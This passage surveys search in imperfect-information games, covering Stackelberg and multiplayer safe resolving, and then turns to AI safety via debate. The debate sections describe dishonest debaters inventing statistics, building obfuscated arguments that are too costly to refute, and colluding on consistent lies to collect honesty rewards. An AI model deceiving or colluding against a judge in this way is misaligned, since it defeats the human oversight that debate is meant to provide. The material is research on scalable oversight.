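*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that applies this search to a much stronger blueprint. One neural network arranges the pieces at the start, and another chooses moves and estimates who will win. Both learn from self-play. A third, the *belief network*, learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces by training on self-play games, where their identities are known. It guesses the pieces one at a time, taking earlier guesses into account so that the complete arrangement is plausible.

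Before each move, Ataraxos draws arrangements from the belief network and tries its possible moves. It runs about 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, counting both players' moves, then takes the network's estimate of the result at the end of each. This took about 1.3 seconds per move. Ataraxos can change its strategy by a larger step than in training, because the estimates are more accurate and the change affects no other position.

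Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, received money for each win or draw, and had time between games to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

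Training Ataraxos's strategy took a week on 16 graphics processors, and training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an earlier program that played without search and reached the top three on an online Stratego platform. According to Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos trained on about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash, at a five-hundredth of the computing cost. These savings come from better training and faster software, so the comparison doesn't show how much search contributes. In separate tests, Ataraxos played better with deeper searches and more samples, but nobody has measured its exploitability.

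### Continuing to train during the game

A single update limits both the possible gains and the possible damage. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (August 2026), Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm let the program keep training for several seconds before each move, starting from the current position. They also found a way to do this inside a resolving gadget without building the gadget game in memory.

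The program starts with a copy of its blueprint network and repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. A belief model draws one of the positions that the game could be in.
2. A small temporary network, which starts out random, gives the probability that the opponent enters the subgame instead of stopping.
3. The program plays the game to the end from that position, with the copied network choosing both players' moves.
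4. It compares the opponent's value for entering with the blueprint's estimate for stopping, and adjusts the temporary network towards the better choice.
5. It adjusts the copied network to make successful moves more likely. The adjustment is smaller if the opponent would probably have stopped.

The belief model works somewhat like a language model. Given either the information available to the program or the public information, it generates a sequence of moves and chance events that could have produced that information. For the gadget game, the samples must not depend on how likely the opponent was to make those moves, so training gives more weight to sequences the opponent was unlikely to play. If the opponent's moves had a probability of one in ten, the example counts ten times.

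As the program's strategy changes during a game, the belief model has to change with it. The program keeps its updated networks from one decision to the next, then returns to the blueprint after the game. In early tests without this reset, what the network learned in one subgame affected its play in others and made it weaker overall, because a neural network uses the same parameters everywhere. A poker solver that stores each probability separately doesn't have this problem.

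In principle, the gadget keeps its guarantee with any training method that reaches an equilibrium of the gadget game, but in these experiments training had only a few seconds to reach one. The theorem also requires the payoff for stopping to be the opponent's counterfactual best-response value. The experiments instead used an estimate of what the opponent earns if both players follow the blueprint.

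Kubíček and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and a tiny version of Battleship, using blueprints from early, middle and late in training. Every kind of search improved the most exploitable blueprints, and the resolving gadget helped most. But with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget seemed to make the program slightly more exploitable, even when it had more time. Kubíček and colleagues suspect that the solutions had not converged and that errors built up from one subgame to the next. The belief model, the stopping values and the random play-outs also add noise, which matters more when the blueprint has little room to improve.

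Further tests used Battleship on 7×7 and 10×10 boards and ten-card Goofspiel, where exact measurement is impractical. Search played against a blueprint from a separate training run, which got the same extra time to continue training from the start of the game. In Battleship, search won more than 80% of games. Every method that trained for many steps did better than a single update, which gained very little in Battleship. Unsafe solving often did better than the gadget in these matches, though it may also have been more exploitable. Giving the knowledge-limited version more time seemed to make it worse.

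### How far a magnet can hold a strategy

Training for many steps with a fixed magnet also has a guarantee of its own, even without a gadget. Suppose the reference strategies have exploitability $\epsilon$, counting what both players together could gain by deviating. Let $R$ be the largest payoff in the game and $\eta$ the strength of the pull towards the reference. If training reaches the equilibrium of the game with this pull included, then, as Kubíček and colleagues prove,

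$$\text{exploitability}\;\le\;\epsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\eta}}$$

The proof first bounds how far the strategies can move from the reference. Moving can gain the players at most $\epsilon$ in total, and the pull subtracts $\eta$ for each unit of distance, so they move at most $\epsilon/\eta$. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Payoffs change by at most an amount proportional to the square root of this distance, which gives the second term.

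| $\epsilon$ | $\eta$ | Bound with $R=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.02 |

With a reference exploitability of 0.01 and a pull of 1, the bound is 0.21, or 21 times the exploitability of the reference. With the pull of 0.2 that Kubíček and colleagues used in their main experiments, it is 0.46. A much stronger pull tightens the bound but barely lets the strategy change. The bound is always higher than $\epsilon$, so it limits the harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement. Solving a gadget game exactly, by contrast, guarantees no harm.

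The bound describes the worst case, and results can be much better. In rock-paper-scissors and a version of matching pennies, Kubíček and colleagues started from blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02. Unsafe training with a fixed magnet stayed close to equilibrium, but when the magnet followed the strategy, as it does in ordinary training, the program gradually moved to a best response that an opponent could exploit.

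However, the theorem assumes the program solves the whole game at once. During play, it solves one subgame at a time, with a fixed assumption about how the opponent got there. The bound then applies only inside that subgame, where the opponent cannot change earlier moves. In the full game the opponent can change them, and small changes in separate subgames may all shift the program's play in the same direction. In the game with a hundred secret numbers, suppose a magnet limits each correction to a shift from 52% heads to 45%. One correction has almost no effect on the average. But if the program makes all hundred corrections, an opponent who always chooses tails earns 0.1 per round, compared with the 0.04 that the blueprint allowed.

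The theorem also concerns strategies written as probabilities over complete plans for the game, while these networks learn separate probabilities for each decision. For a strategy that a program assembles from many searches, the bound therefore suggests that changes will be moderate but does not guarantee it.

### Strong play from training alone

Search may not be necessary for superhuman play in these games. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players can see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network for it by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, using only wins and losses as the reward. There is no mention of search during play in the abstract. According to the abstract, the strongest version for actual play was a running average of the network's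 parameters from training, which suggests that the network chooses its moves directly.

The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder for one-on-one games. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, though they still won 26% and 36% of their games. These scores don't show whether search would make the program stronger, but Ataraxos, which also learned by self-play, did improve when it searched.

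## More than two players, and payoffs that do not cancel

The guarantees described so far cover two players with exactly opposed interests. In games with more players, or with payoffs that do not cancel, it is unclear what strategy a program should aim for, which is one reason Schmid leaves these games out of his thesis. Their equilibria are harder to compute and protect a player less. Players in a two-player zero-sum game lose nothing by following different equilibria, but in these other games the mismatch can hurt them. When two people meet in a corridor, for example, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

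### Where the two-player proof breaks

The safety proof for resolving shows that the opponent's best response earns no more against the new strategy than against the blueprint. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program loses exactly what the opponent wins, so this also limits the program's losses. That limit can fail if payoffs do not cancel, because a new strategy could make both players worse off, or if there is a third player, because points can move to or from that player.

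Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, study games in which three or more players each act for themselves. Exploitability has no standard definition there, so they use the *best-response gap*. Let $\sigma$ now stand for a complete set of strategies, one for each player. Player $p$'s gain from deviating, and the gap, are

$$G_p(\sigma)=\max_{\tau_p}u_p(\tau_p,\sigma_{-p})-u_p(\sigma),\qquad \text{Gap}(\sigma)=\max_p G_p(\sigma)$$

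Here $\tau_p$ is any strategy that $p$ could switch to while the others keep theirs. The gap is the most that any single player could gain by switching, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples shows how value can move between opponents unnoticed. The program chooses X or Y, the second player chooses to stay or leave, and the third player makes no choice.

| Program | Second player | Program earns | Second player earns | Third player earns |
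|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | Stay | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Y | Leave | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, the program plays X and the second player stays. Nobody can gain by deviating, so the gap is 0. If the program switches to Y, it still earns 0, but the second player loses a point to the third. The second player could avoid this by leaving, so the gap rises to 1. If the second player did leave, the program would lose the point instead.

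The second player's best response is worth 0 both before and after the change, so that player's margin is 0 and does not show the harm. The only negative margin belongs to the third player, who has gained a point. To find harm to one opponent, the program therefore has to check what all the others have gained.

### A bound on the harm from one update

Li and Huang turn this observation into a *certificate*, a number that the program computes after solving a subgame and that bounds how much the gap can have risen. The certificate adds up four kinds of term:

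- The *unrealized value* $A$ is how much more the program could have earned by changing its play in the subgame, if everyone else followed the blueprint.
- The *solve error* $\varepsilon$ is the part of $A$ that the new strategy fails to collect. Against opponents who follow the blueprint, the program's payoff therefore changes by $A-\varepsilon$.
- Each opponent $q$ has a *margin deficit* $D_q$, which adds up the sizes of that opponent's negative margins. Each margin counts in proportion to the probability that chance and the other players would let $q$ reach that information set. The margins here start from what $q$ would earn if everyone followed the blueprint, rather than from $q$'s best response to it.
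- The last term, $\Theta$, limits how much the update can change the total of all players' payoffs. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.

If $\sigma'$ is the set of strategies after the update, then

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma')\le\text{Gap}(\sigma)+A+\varepsilon+\sum_q D_q+\Theta$$

A player's gain from deviating is the value of their best response minus their current payoff. The value of the program's best response stays the same because nobody else has changed strategy. Its payoff rises by $A-\varepsilon$, so its gain from deviating grows by at most $\varepsilon$.

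An opponent's gain from deviating can grow because the value of their best response rises, which it can do by at most their margin deficit, or because their current earnings fall. If the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, whatever this opponent lost went to the program or to other opponents. The program received $A-\varepsilon$, and each other opponent received at most their own deficit. Only this step requires a constant total, and if the total can change, the proof adds $\Theta$.

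Put together, these steps give a slightly sharper result, in which the gap rises by at most the larger of $\varepsilon$ and $A-\varepsilon+\sum_q D_q+\Theta$.

A two-player zero-sum game illustrates the first term. The opponent either ends the game, in which case the program loses 1 point, or continues. If the opponent continues, the program chooses between a tie and winning 1 point. In the blueprint, the opponent continues and the program takes the tie. Each player could gain 1 by deviating, the program by taking the win and the opponent by ending the game, so the gap is 1. If the program switches to the win, it has nothing left to gain, but the opponent now loses 1 and could instead win 1 by ending the game, so the gap rises to 2. The certificate allows exactly this rise, since $A$ is 1 and the other terms are 0.

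However, the program is no more exploitable than before. A best-responding opponent ends the game whatever the program would choose, so both strategies have an exploitability of 0. The gap rose only because the program took advantage of a mistake in the opponent's blueprint. The gap can therefore rise without the program becoming easier to beat. The sum of the two players' gains from deviating is also unchanged, at 2. Li and Huang prove a separate bound on this sum, and its only terms are the margin deficits and the change in total payoff.

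In another of their games, the program can cost an opponent a point at no benefit to itself, and in a fourth it gives up a point it already had. Each game isolates a different cause:

| What the update does | $A$ | $\varepsilon$ | Sum of $D_q$ | $\Theta$ | Rise in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a win instead of a tie | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves a point between opponents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
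| Costs an opponent a point for nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a point to the opponent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the simple sum would allow a rise of 2, while the sharper bound gives the correct answer of 1.

With two players, a gadget game can enforce these limits in advance, using an opening chance move whose odds leave out the opponent's own choices. It can't simply do the same with three. The correct odds for the second and third players each include the other's earlier choices but not their own, so no single chance move can be right for both. In one near-equilibrium example, the standard gadget gave margins of −0.46 and −0.74 for an update that changed nothing. The program therefore solves the subgame first, by any method, and keeps the blueprint if the certificate is too high.

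### Tests in small poker games

Li and Huang tested this rule in three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Their blueprints ranged from poor to good. Some came from short runs of CFR, one came from an abstraction, and others had 5% to 20% random play mixed in. In each subgame, the program took the role of each player still in the hand, one at a time. This gave 56 updates per method in Kuhn and 540 in Leduc.

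The simplest method replaced the program's play with a best response to the other players' blueprints. The standard gadget came from two-player resolving. A corrected version chose the starting positions using every player's blueprint probabilities, as unsafe solving does. Li and Huang called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and let the program use an update only if the certificate was at most 0.02. They used a version of the certificate that also accounts for how much each player could already gain by deviating from the blueprint.

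| Game | Method | Harmful updates | Updates accepted | Largest rise in gap among accepted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% | 0.007 |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% | 0.018 |
| Kuhn | Corrected gadget | 20% | 43% | 0.017 |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% | 0.009 |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% | 0.014 |
| Leduc | Corrected gadget | 2% | 87% | 0.008 |

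The program accepted no harmful updates, as the theorem guarantees, but it also rejected some harmless ones. With the standard gadget, these rejected harmless updates made up about 12% of all updates in Leduc and about 30% in Kuhn. The rule allows small increases. If the program had required a certificate of zero or less, it would have accepted about half the updates in Leduc and none in Kuhn. Small increases can accumulate when a program solves several times in a hand, because the bounds for successive updates add up.

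Smaller changes also reduced harm. In Kuhn poker, moving only a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the standard gadget's solution cut the share of harmful updates from 29% to 2%.

When the house takes part of the pot, $\Theta$, the advance limit on the change in total payoff, can be very loose. With a 10% fee in Kuhn poker, $\Theta$ reached 0.29 antes, while the total changed by at most 0.001. Once the program has the new strategy, it can calculate the actual change and use that in place of $\Theta$, and the certificate remains valid.

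In six-player Kuhn poker, solving a subgame with the gadget took a median of 170 minutes, while computing the certificate took 27 seconds. But calculating the true gap of the whole game took about as long as computing the certificate, so in a game this small the program could have measured the harm directly. The certificate becomes useful when the subgame is a small part of the game. As Li and Huang enlarged the rest of a test game, the time for the certificate stayed at 2 milliseconds, while the time for an exact measurement grew from 2 to 145 milliseconds.

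The certificate has not yet scaled to games as large as those Pluribus plays. It requires calculating every opponent's exact best response to the end of the subgame. A program that stops its search early has values for only some continuations, and an opponent's best response may lie outside them. The program would then underestimate the margin deficit and accept a harmful update. Li and Huang call this the main open problem. The theorem also covers only one player updating at a time while the others keep to the blueprint. The gap measures only what a single player could gain by deviating, and two opponents who changed their strategies together could gain more.

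Some games have many players but only two sides, as when two poker players agree to split their winnings and play against a third. Li and Huang cite work from 2022 by Zhang, Carminati and colleagues that extends subgame solving to a team facing a single adversary. The adversary loses whatever the team wins, so the reasoning from two-player games mostly still applies. However, teammates cannot see each other's cards. If a program treated the team as one player, that player would have to forget one hand while playing the other, and the two-player safety proof assumes that players never forget. The method also requires that teammates share the same goal.

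### When one player commits first

Payoffs that do not cancel also cause trouble in two-player games. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader announces a strategy, which may be random, and a follower then chooses a best response to it. The leader could be airport police planning patrols that an attacker can observe, or a debate judge who announces in advance how they will decide.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

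| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader will choose a, which is better than b against either column. The follower answers with c, and each earns 1. But if the leader commits to playing a and b with equal probability, c and d are both worth 0.5 to the follower. By convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor and chooses d, which gives the leader 2.5. The convention matters little, because the leader could play b slightly more often and make d strictly better for the follower.

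A solution in which the leader commits to the best possible strategy and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. It gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium, and the same payoff in two-player zero-sum games.

Commitment also affects games in which nothing is hidden. In an example from *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (2022), the leader earns 0 under backward induction, where both players choose the best move at every position. If the leader instead commits to choosing at random later on, the follower finds it just worthwhile to stay in the game, and the leader earns 4.5. The leader's best plan for a position can therefore depend on how that plan influences the follower's earlier choices.

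This changes what safety requires. Ling and Brown (2021), in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, call search safe if the leader earns at least as much as with the blueprint, assuming the follower knows how the leader will search and responds optimally. In their first example, chance picks branch A or B with equal probability, and the follower then leaves or stays. Staying leads to a subgame that the leader can search. The table again lists the leader's payoff first.

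| Branch | Follower leaves | Follower stays, blueprint | Follower stays, after naive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the blueprint, the follower stays in A and leaves in B, so the leader averages 1.5. Naive search looks for a better strategy in each subgame and takes the follower's decision to stay as given. It raises the leader's payoff by 1 in both subgames. But the follower, expecting this, now leaves in A and stays in B, and the leader's average falls to 0.5.

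To prevent this, the leader must ensure that staying is worth at least 0 to the follower in A, so that the follower still stays, and at most 2 in B, so that the follower still leaves. In a two-player zero-sum game, only upper limits are necessary. If search makes a subgame worse for the opponent, who then avoids it, the opponent does no better than before, so the program does no worse. When payoffs do not cancel, both players can end up worse off if the opponent avoids a subgame.

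Searching in several subgames causes a further problem. Suppose the follower can leave, which earns both players 0, or stay, which leads with equal probability to one of two identical subgames, each worth 1 to both players. Search can change the payoffs in a subgame to 2 for the leader and −1 for the follower. If the leader changes only one subgame, staying is worth 0 on average to the follower, who still stays, and the leader earns 1.5 on average. If the leader changes both, the follower leaves and the leader earns 0. The leader has to divide the follower's surplus between the subgames, much as Reach solving has to divide a gift.

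Ling and Brown's method first computes the follower's best response to the blueprint throughout the game, then sets limits that keep this response optimal. For example, if the follower's best move is worth 3 and the next best 2, the leader can keep the first at 2.5 or more and the second at 2.5 or less. If a move leads to two information sets that contribute 2 and 3 to its value, and the move needs to be worth only 3, the 2 spare points are split equally, so each contribution may fall by 1. During play, the leader searches for the best strategy within the limits for the current subgame. The blueprint satisfies all the limits, so a solution always exists.

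Keeping the follower's response fixed makes the method safe but rules out some improvements. Suppose the leader could find a strategy for subgame B that earned the leader 5 and the follower 3. The follower would now stay in B, and the leader's average would rise from 1.5 to 3. The method would reject this strategy because it gives the follower more than 2.

Ling and Brown tested the method on three games whose payoffs do not cancel: a two-stage matrix game, Goofspiel and a larger version of Leduc hold'em. In the large games, search produced better strategies than solving the whole game in advance and took much less computation. But the leader must be able to calculate the follower's best response to the whole blueprint, which requires knowing the follower's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that defenders in real security problems generally don't know an attacker's payoffs exactly.

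### Recommendations from a mediator

Players whose interests partly agree may do better with a mediator. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the mediator privately recommends a move to each player, and nobody can gain by disobeying. In the version for games with several stages, players receive each recommendation only when they reach the decision it applies to. The mediator's plan has to cover combinations of both players' moves, so it quickly becomes very large, with more than $10^8$ entries for Battleship on a 3×2 board.

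*Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Ling and Fang, 2022) lets the mediator start from a rough plan and refine it only for the subgame that the players reach. The mediator publishes the method for choosing recommendations instead of the complete plan. Ling and Fang judge a plan by the players' total payoff and by how much a player could gain by disobeying, and their methods guarantee that refinement never makes the plan worse. The guarantee covers two-player games without chance moves, which excludes poker because its cards are dealt at random. In the games it covers, the plan divides into separate parts for the different subgames, so the mediator can refine one part without recalculating the others.

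## What kind of game an AI debate is

A debate has a game tree, much as chess does. The players are the two debaters, a move is a short statement, and a position is the transcript so far. The judge names the winner but is not a player, because the judge has nothing to win or lose. In Go, the final score determines the winner, and Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

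If the judge always applies the same standard, and both debaters see everything and speak in turn, every information set contains a single transcript. The debate is then a two-player zero-sum game with nothing hidden, and backward induction gives the best strategy. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge would favour Alice after her objection and Bob after his reply. If Alice has no better objection, a debater who looks far enough ahead will see that opening with Alaska loses.

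Irving and colleagues also built a debate small enough to play by search alone, with no trained network to guide the players. Two programs see a handwritten digit, and the judge, a neural network trained in advance, does not. One program names the correct digit and the other commits to a wrong one. They take turns revealing white pixels, six in total, and the judge decides which of the two digits fits the pixels better. Both programs chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won on 88.9% of images, even though the dishonest program could pick the most promising of the nine wrong digits. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to one digit, the honest program won on 74.4%.

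Conversely, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that any two-player zero-sum game can serve as a debate about who wins it.

### Where hidden information comes in

Speaking in turn can give one side an advantage, as in the digit game, where it favours whoever moves second. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could speak simultaneously instead. But each would then choose a statement without seeing the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the best strategy might require randomness.

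Some protocols hide information on purpose. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses *cross-examination*, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers. This makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. But the copies resemble poker teammates who cannot see each other's cards, so the two-player safety proof for subgame solving does not apply when they are treated as a single player.

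A debate with an unpredictable judge can still be a game without hidden information. If both debaters know the odds of each verdict, the verdict is like a roll of dice, and backward induction can use the probability of winning. The same is true if the debaters are equally unsure of the judge's opinions, since both average over the same possibilities. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the judge decides after each round whether to give feedback or to end the debate and vote. This adds no hidden information if both debaters see the feedback. Hidden information becomes a problem when one debater knows the judge better than the other does.

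A debater may also know where its own argument is weak. If it has invented a statistic, its opponent may have to guess which of several figures is false. Even when a flaw is visible in principle, finding it may take more computation than the opponent has. Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make a game without hidden information behave as if it had some. They suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which should make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

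### When one debater's loss is not the other's gain

A debate stops being zero-sum if the judge can reward or punish both sides together. If a judge takes 0.2 points from each debater whenever a debate becomes confusing, both gain from keeping it simple, and a debater might drop a sound objection because it takes too long to explain. Rewarding both debaters for honesty has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues point out that the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

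A judge with interests of their own becomes a third player, and the guarantees for two players no longer apply. The same can happen with a judge who learns from one debate to the next, since the debaters' arguments affect how the judge will decide later. Some models of oversight treat the overseer as a player. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), for example, one player is a human who decides when to check an AI agent's actions. The debate protocols below instead treat human judgement as a fixed source of answers.

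### Arguments that cost too much to refute

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The judge needs little computation, but the theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power.

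Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below $2^{100}$. Alice states a total and says how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Alice cannot win with a false total if Bob plays perfectly. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{50}$ (a million billion) steps. Making the range four times larger doubles the work.

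In that example the question is hard. A dishonest debater can also take an easy question and make the refutation hard, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates it with a number $x$ that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers below $x$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. Bob has to guess a range, and Alice then divides that range again. For a 300-digit number this continues for about 300 rounds, so Bob will almost certainly guess wrong at some point and lose.

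Bob has a winning strategy in this game, so a theorem about optimal play is still correct, but he cannot compute that strategy. The factors are in effect hidden from him, like a face-down card, even though every statement in the debate is public. Test-time search would help Bob only if it could factor $x$. The same problem arose outside number theory, in Barnes's experiments.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computation

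Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has $T$ steps, an honest debater needs computation roughly proportional to $T\log T$ and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice can no longer use her trick with the ranges, because a complete argument would have to go through an astronomical number of possible factors. But the protocol also excludes true claims whose full justification is too long to write down.

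Another version allows for judgements on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because of a flaw. She states the probability that a human rater would see the flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her figure. An honest debater wins at least three fifths of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of human judgements needed is independent of the argument's length but grows with the square of $K$, which measures how strongly errors in individual judgements can affect the conclusion. Even with $K=1$, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million judgements to settle one objection.

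*Prover-estimator debate* does not require a complete written argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims to examine next and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The stakes grow each round, so Bob loses more when he is caught in an inconsistency than he gained earlier. In the last round, the judge checks Bob's estimate.

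In the prime number example, suppose only one of Alice's ten claims is false. Bob can reply that each is 90% likely to be true but that they are not all true. If Alice picks a claim at random, it will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she picks at random again in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth. Alice can't win a large bet because she doesn't know where Bob is wrong.

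This protocol has to reject some correct arguments as well. If the conclusion changes whenever any one of many small claims changes, tiny errors in Bob's probabilities can hide a large error in the conclusion. The protocol therefore requires *stability*, with a parameter $\rho$ that limits how much such errors can grow. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. A July 2026 version corrected the definition of stability after its authors found an error in the main theorem.

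The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. Committing first normally makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game, but here each debater chooses one program of limited size, and the proof constructs Bob's program from Alice's. If suitable stable arguments exist for almost all questions, Alice answers correctly on average at any near-equilibrium, though the theorem does not guarantee that Bob wins every debate in which she is wrong.

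Bob's program needs to call Alice's up to about

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

times, leaving out a constant factor. Here $q$ is the number of smaller claims in each round, $n$ is the length of the question, $d$ is the number of rounds and $\eta$ is the permitted error. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two claims but more than a billion for ten. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob's program. It constructs the program by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Training would have to find a good strategy some other way.

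*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol with a simpler role for Bob. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones, but now she also says which of them are true. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors. If it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

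Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by picking a paper at random. If she had named only 50 papers, his chance might be as low as one in 50, but he could object that her argument is too sensitive, because a single error could overturn the majority.

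If the sensitivity is at most $\rho$ in every round, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ over $d$ rounds. With 99 smaller claims per round, $\rho=4$ and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64. About 290 repetitions would catch a false answer 99% of the time, while checking every final claim would take 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues present this as a trade-off, in which accepting more sensitive arguments requires more computation at inference time.

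Their guarantee holds for each question separately. They also call honest play a *dominant strategy* because it works whatever the other debater does. Alice can always win with a correct answer that has a suitable argument, and with enough repetitions Bob can almost always defeat an incorrect answer.

| Protocol | What the guarantee covers | Computation for honest play |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Optimal play, for any question in PSPACE | Can be exponential |
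| Doubly efficient debate | Any opponent, if a person could check the full written argument | About $T\log T$ for $T$ steps, more if judgements are uncertain |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stackelberg equilibrium, on average over questions | Alice must be able to answer her smaller claims; Bob needs many calls to Alice's program |
| Li and colleagues | Any opponent, on each question with a suitable stable argument | Alice answers $q$ smaller claims per round; Bob needs about $\rho^d$ repetitions |

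Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs at least on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements on these problems. Better debating alone cannot remove this requirement. The number is especially high for mathematical proofs, in which one false step can ruin the conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

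### Equilibrium and truth

These theorems assume that human judgement defines or reliably reveals the truth on the questions the judge finally has to answer. If it doesn't, a debate can fail even when both debaters play perfectly. The debaters' distance from equilibrium and the equilibrium's distance from the truth are separate errors. Search can reduce the first, but it cannot change which answer the judge's rules reward.

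Suppose Alice can give a true or a false answer, after which both debaters argue as well as possible. The judge accepts the true answer 55% of the time and the false one 60%. Always telling the truth lowers Alice's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, so by that measure she is close to equilibrium. But the equilibrium strategy is to lie every time. If she starts out honest, searching for a better strategy will lower her exploitability and make all her answers false. Irving and colleagues list how debaters behave near equilibrium as an open question, separate from whether training can get them there.

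The digit game shows both errors in practice. Good search raised the honest program's success well above the judge's accuracy on random pixels, but the liar still won on 11.1% of images. In many of these wins, the liar claimed that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the rule that players could reveal only white pixels. Under that rule, the honest program could not disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. Imperfect search also caused some errors. Playing three games for each lie and averaging the results raised the honest program's score from 87.7% to 88.9%, but more search could not remove errors caused by the rule.

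Judging errors can also multiply during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's rule and have to learn it from verdicts. For any number $m$ greater than one, it constructs problems that debaters can learn after at most $m$ wrong answers if the judge is accurate, but only after at least a number proportional to $mk$ if the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts. It also constructs problems that debaters can learn with a few mistakes if they cooperate but cannot learn if they compete. These are worst cases, but they show that competitive training can fail to ever find a winning strategy that exists.

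### Honest answers with a hidden aim

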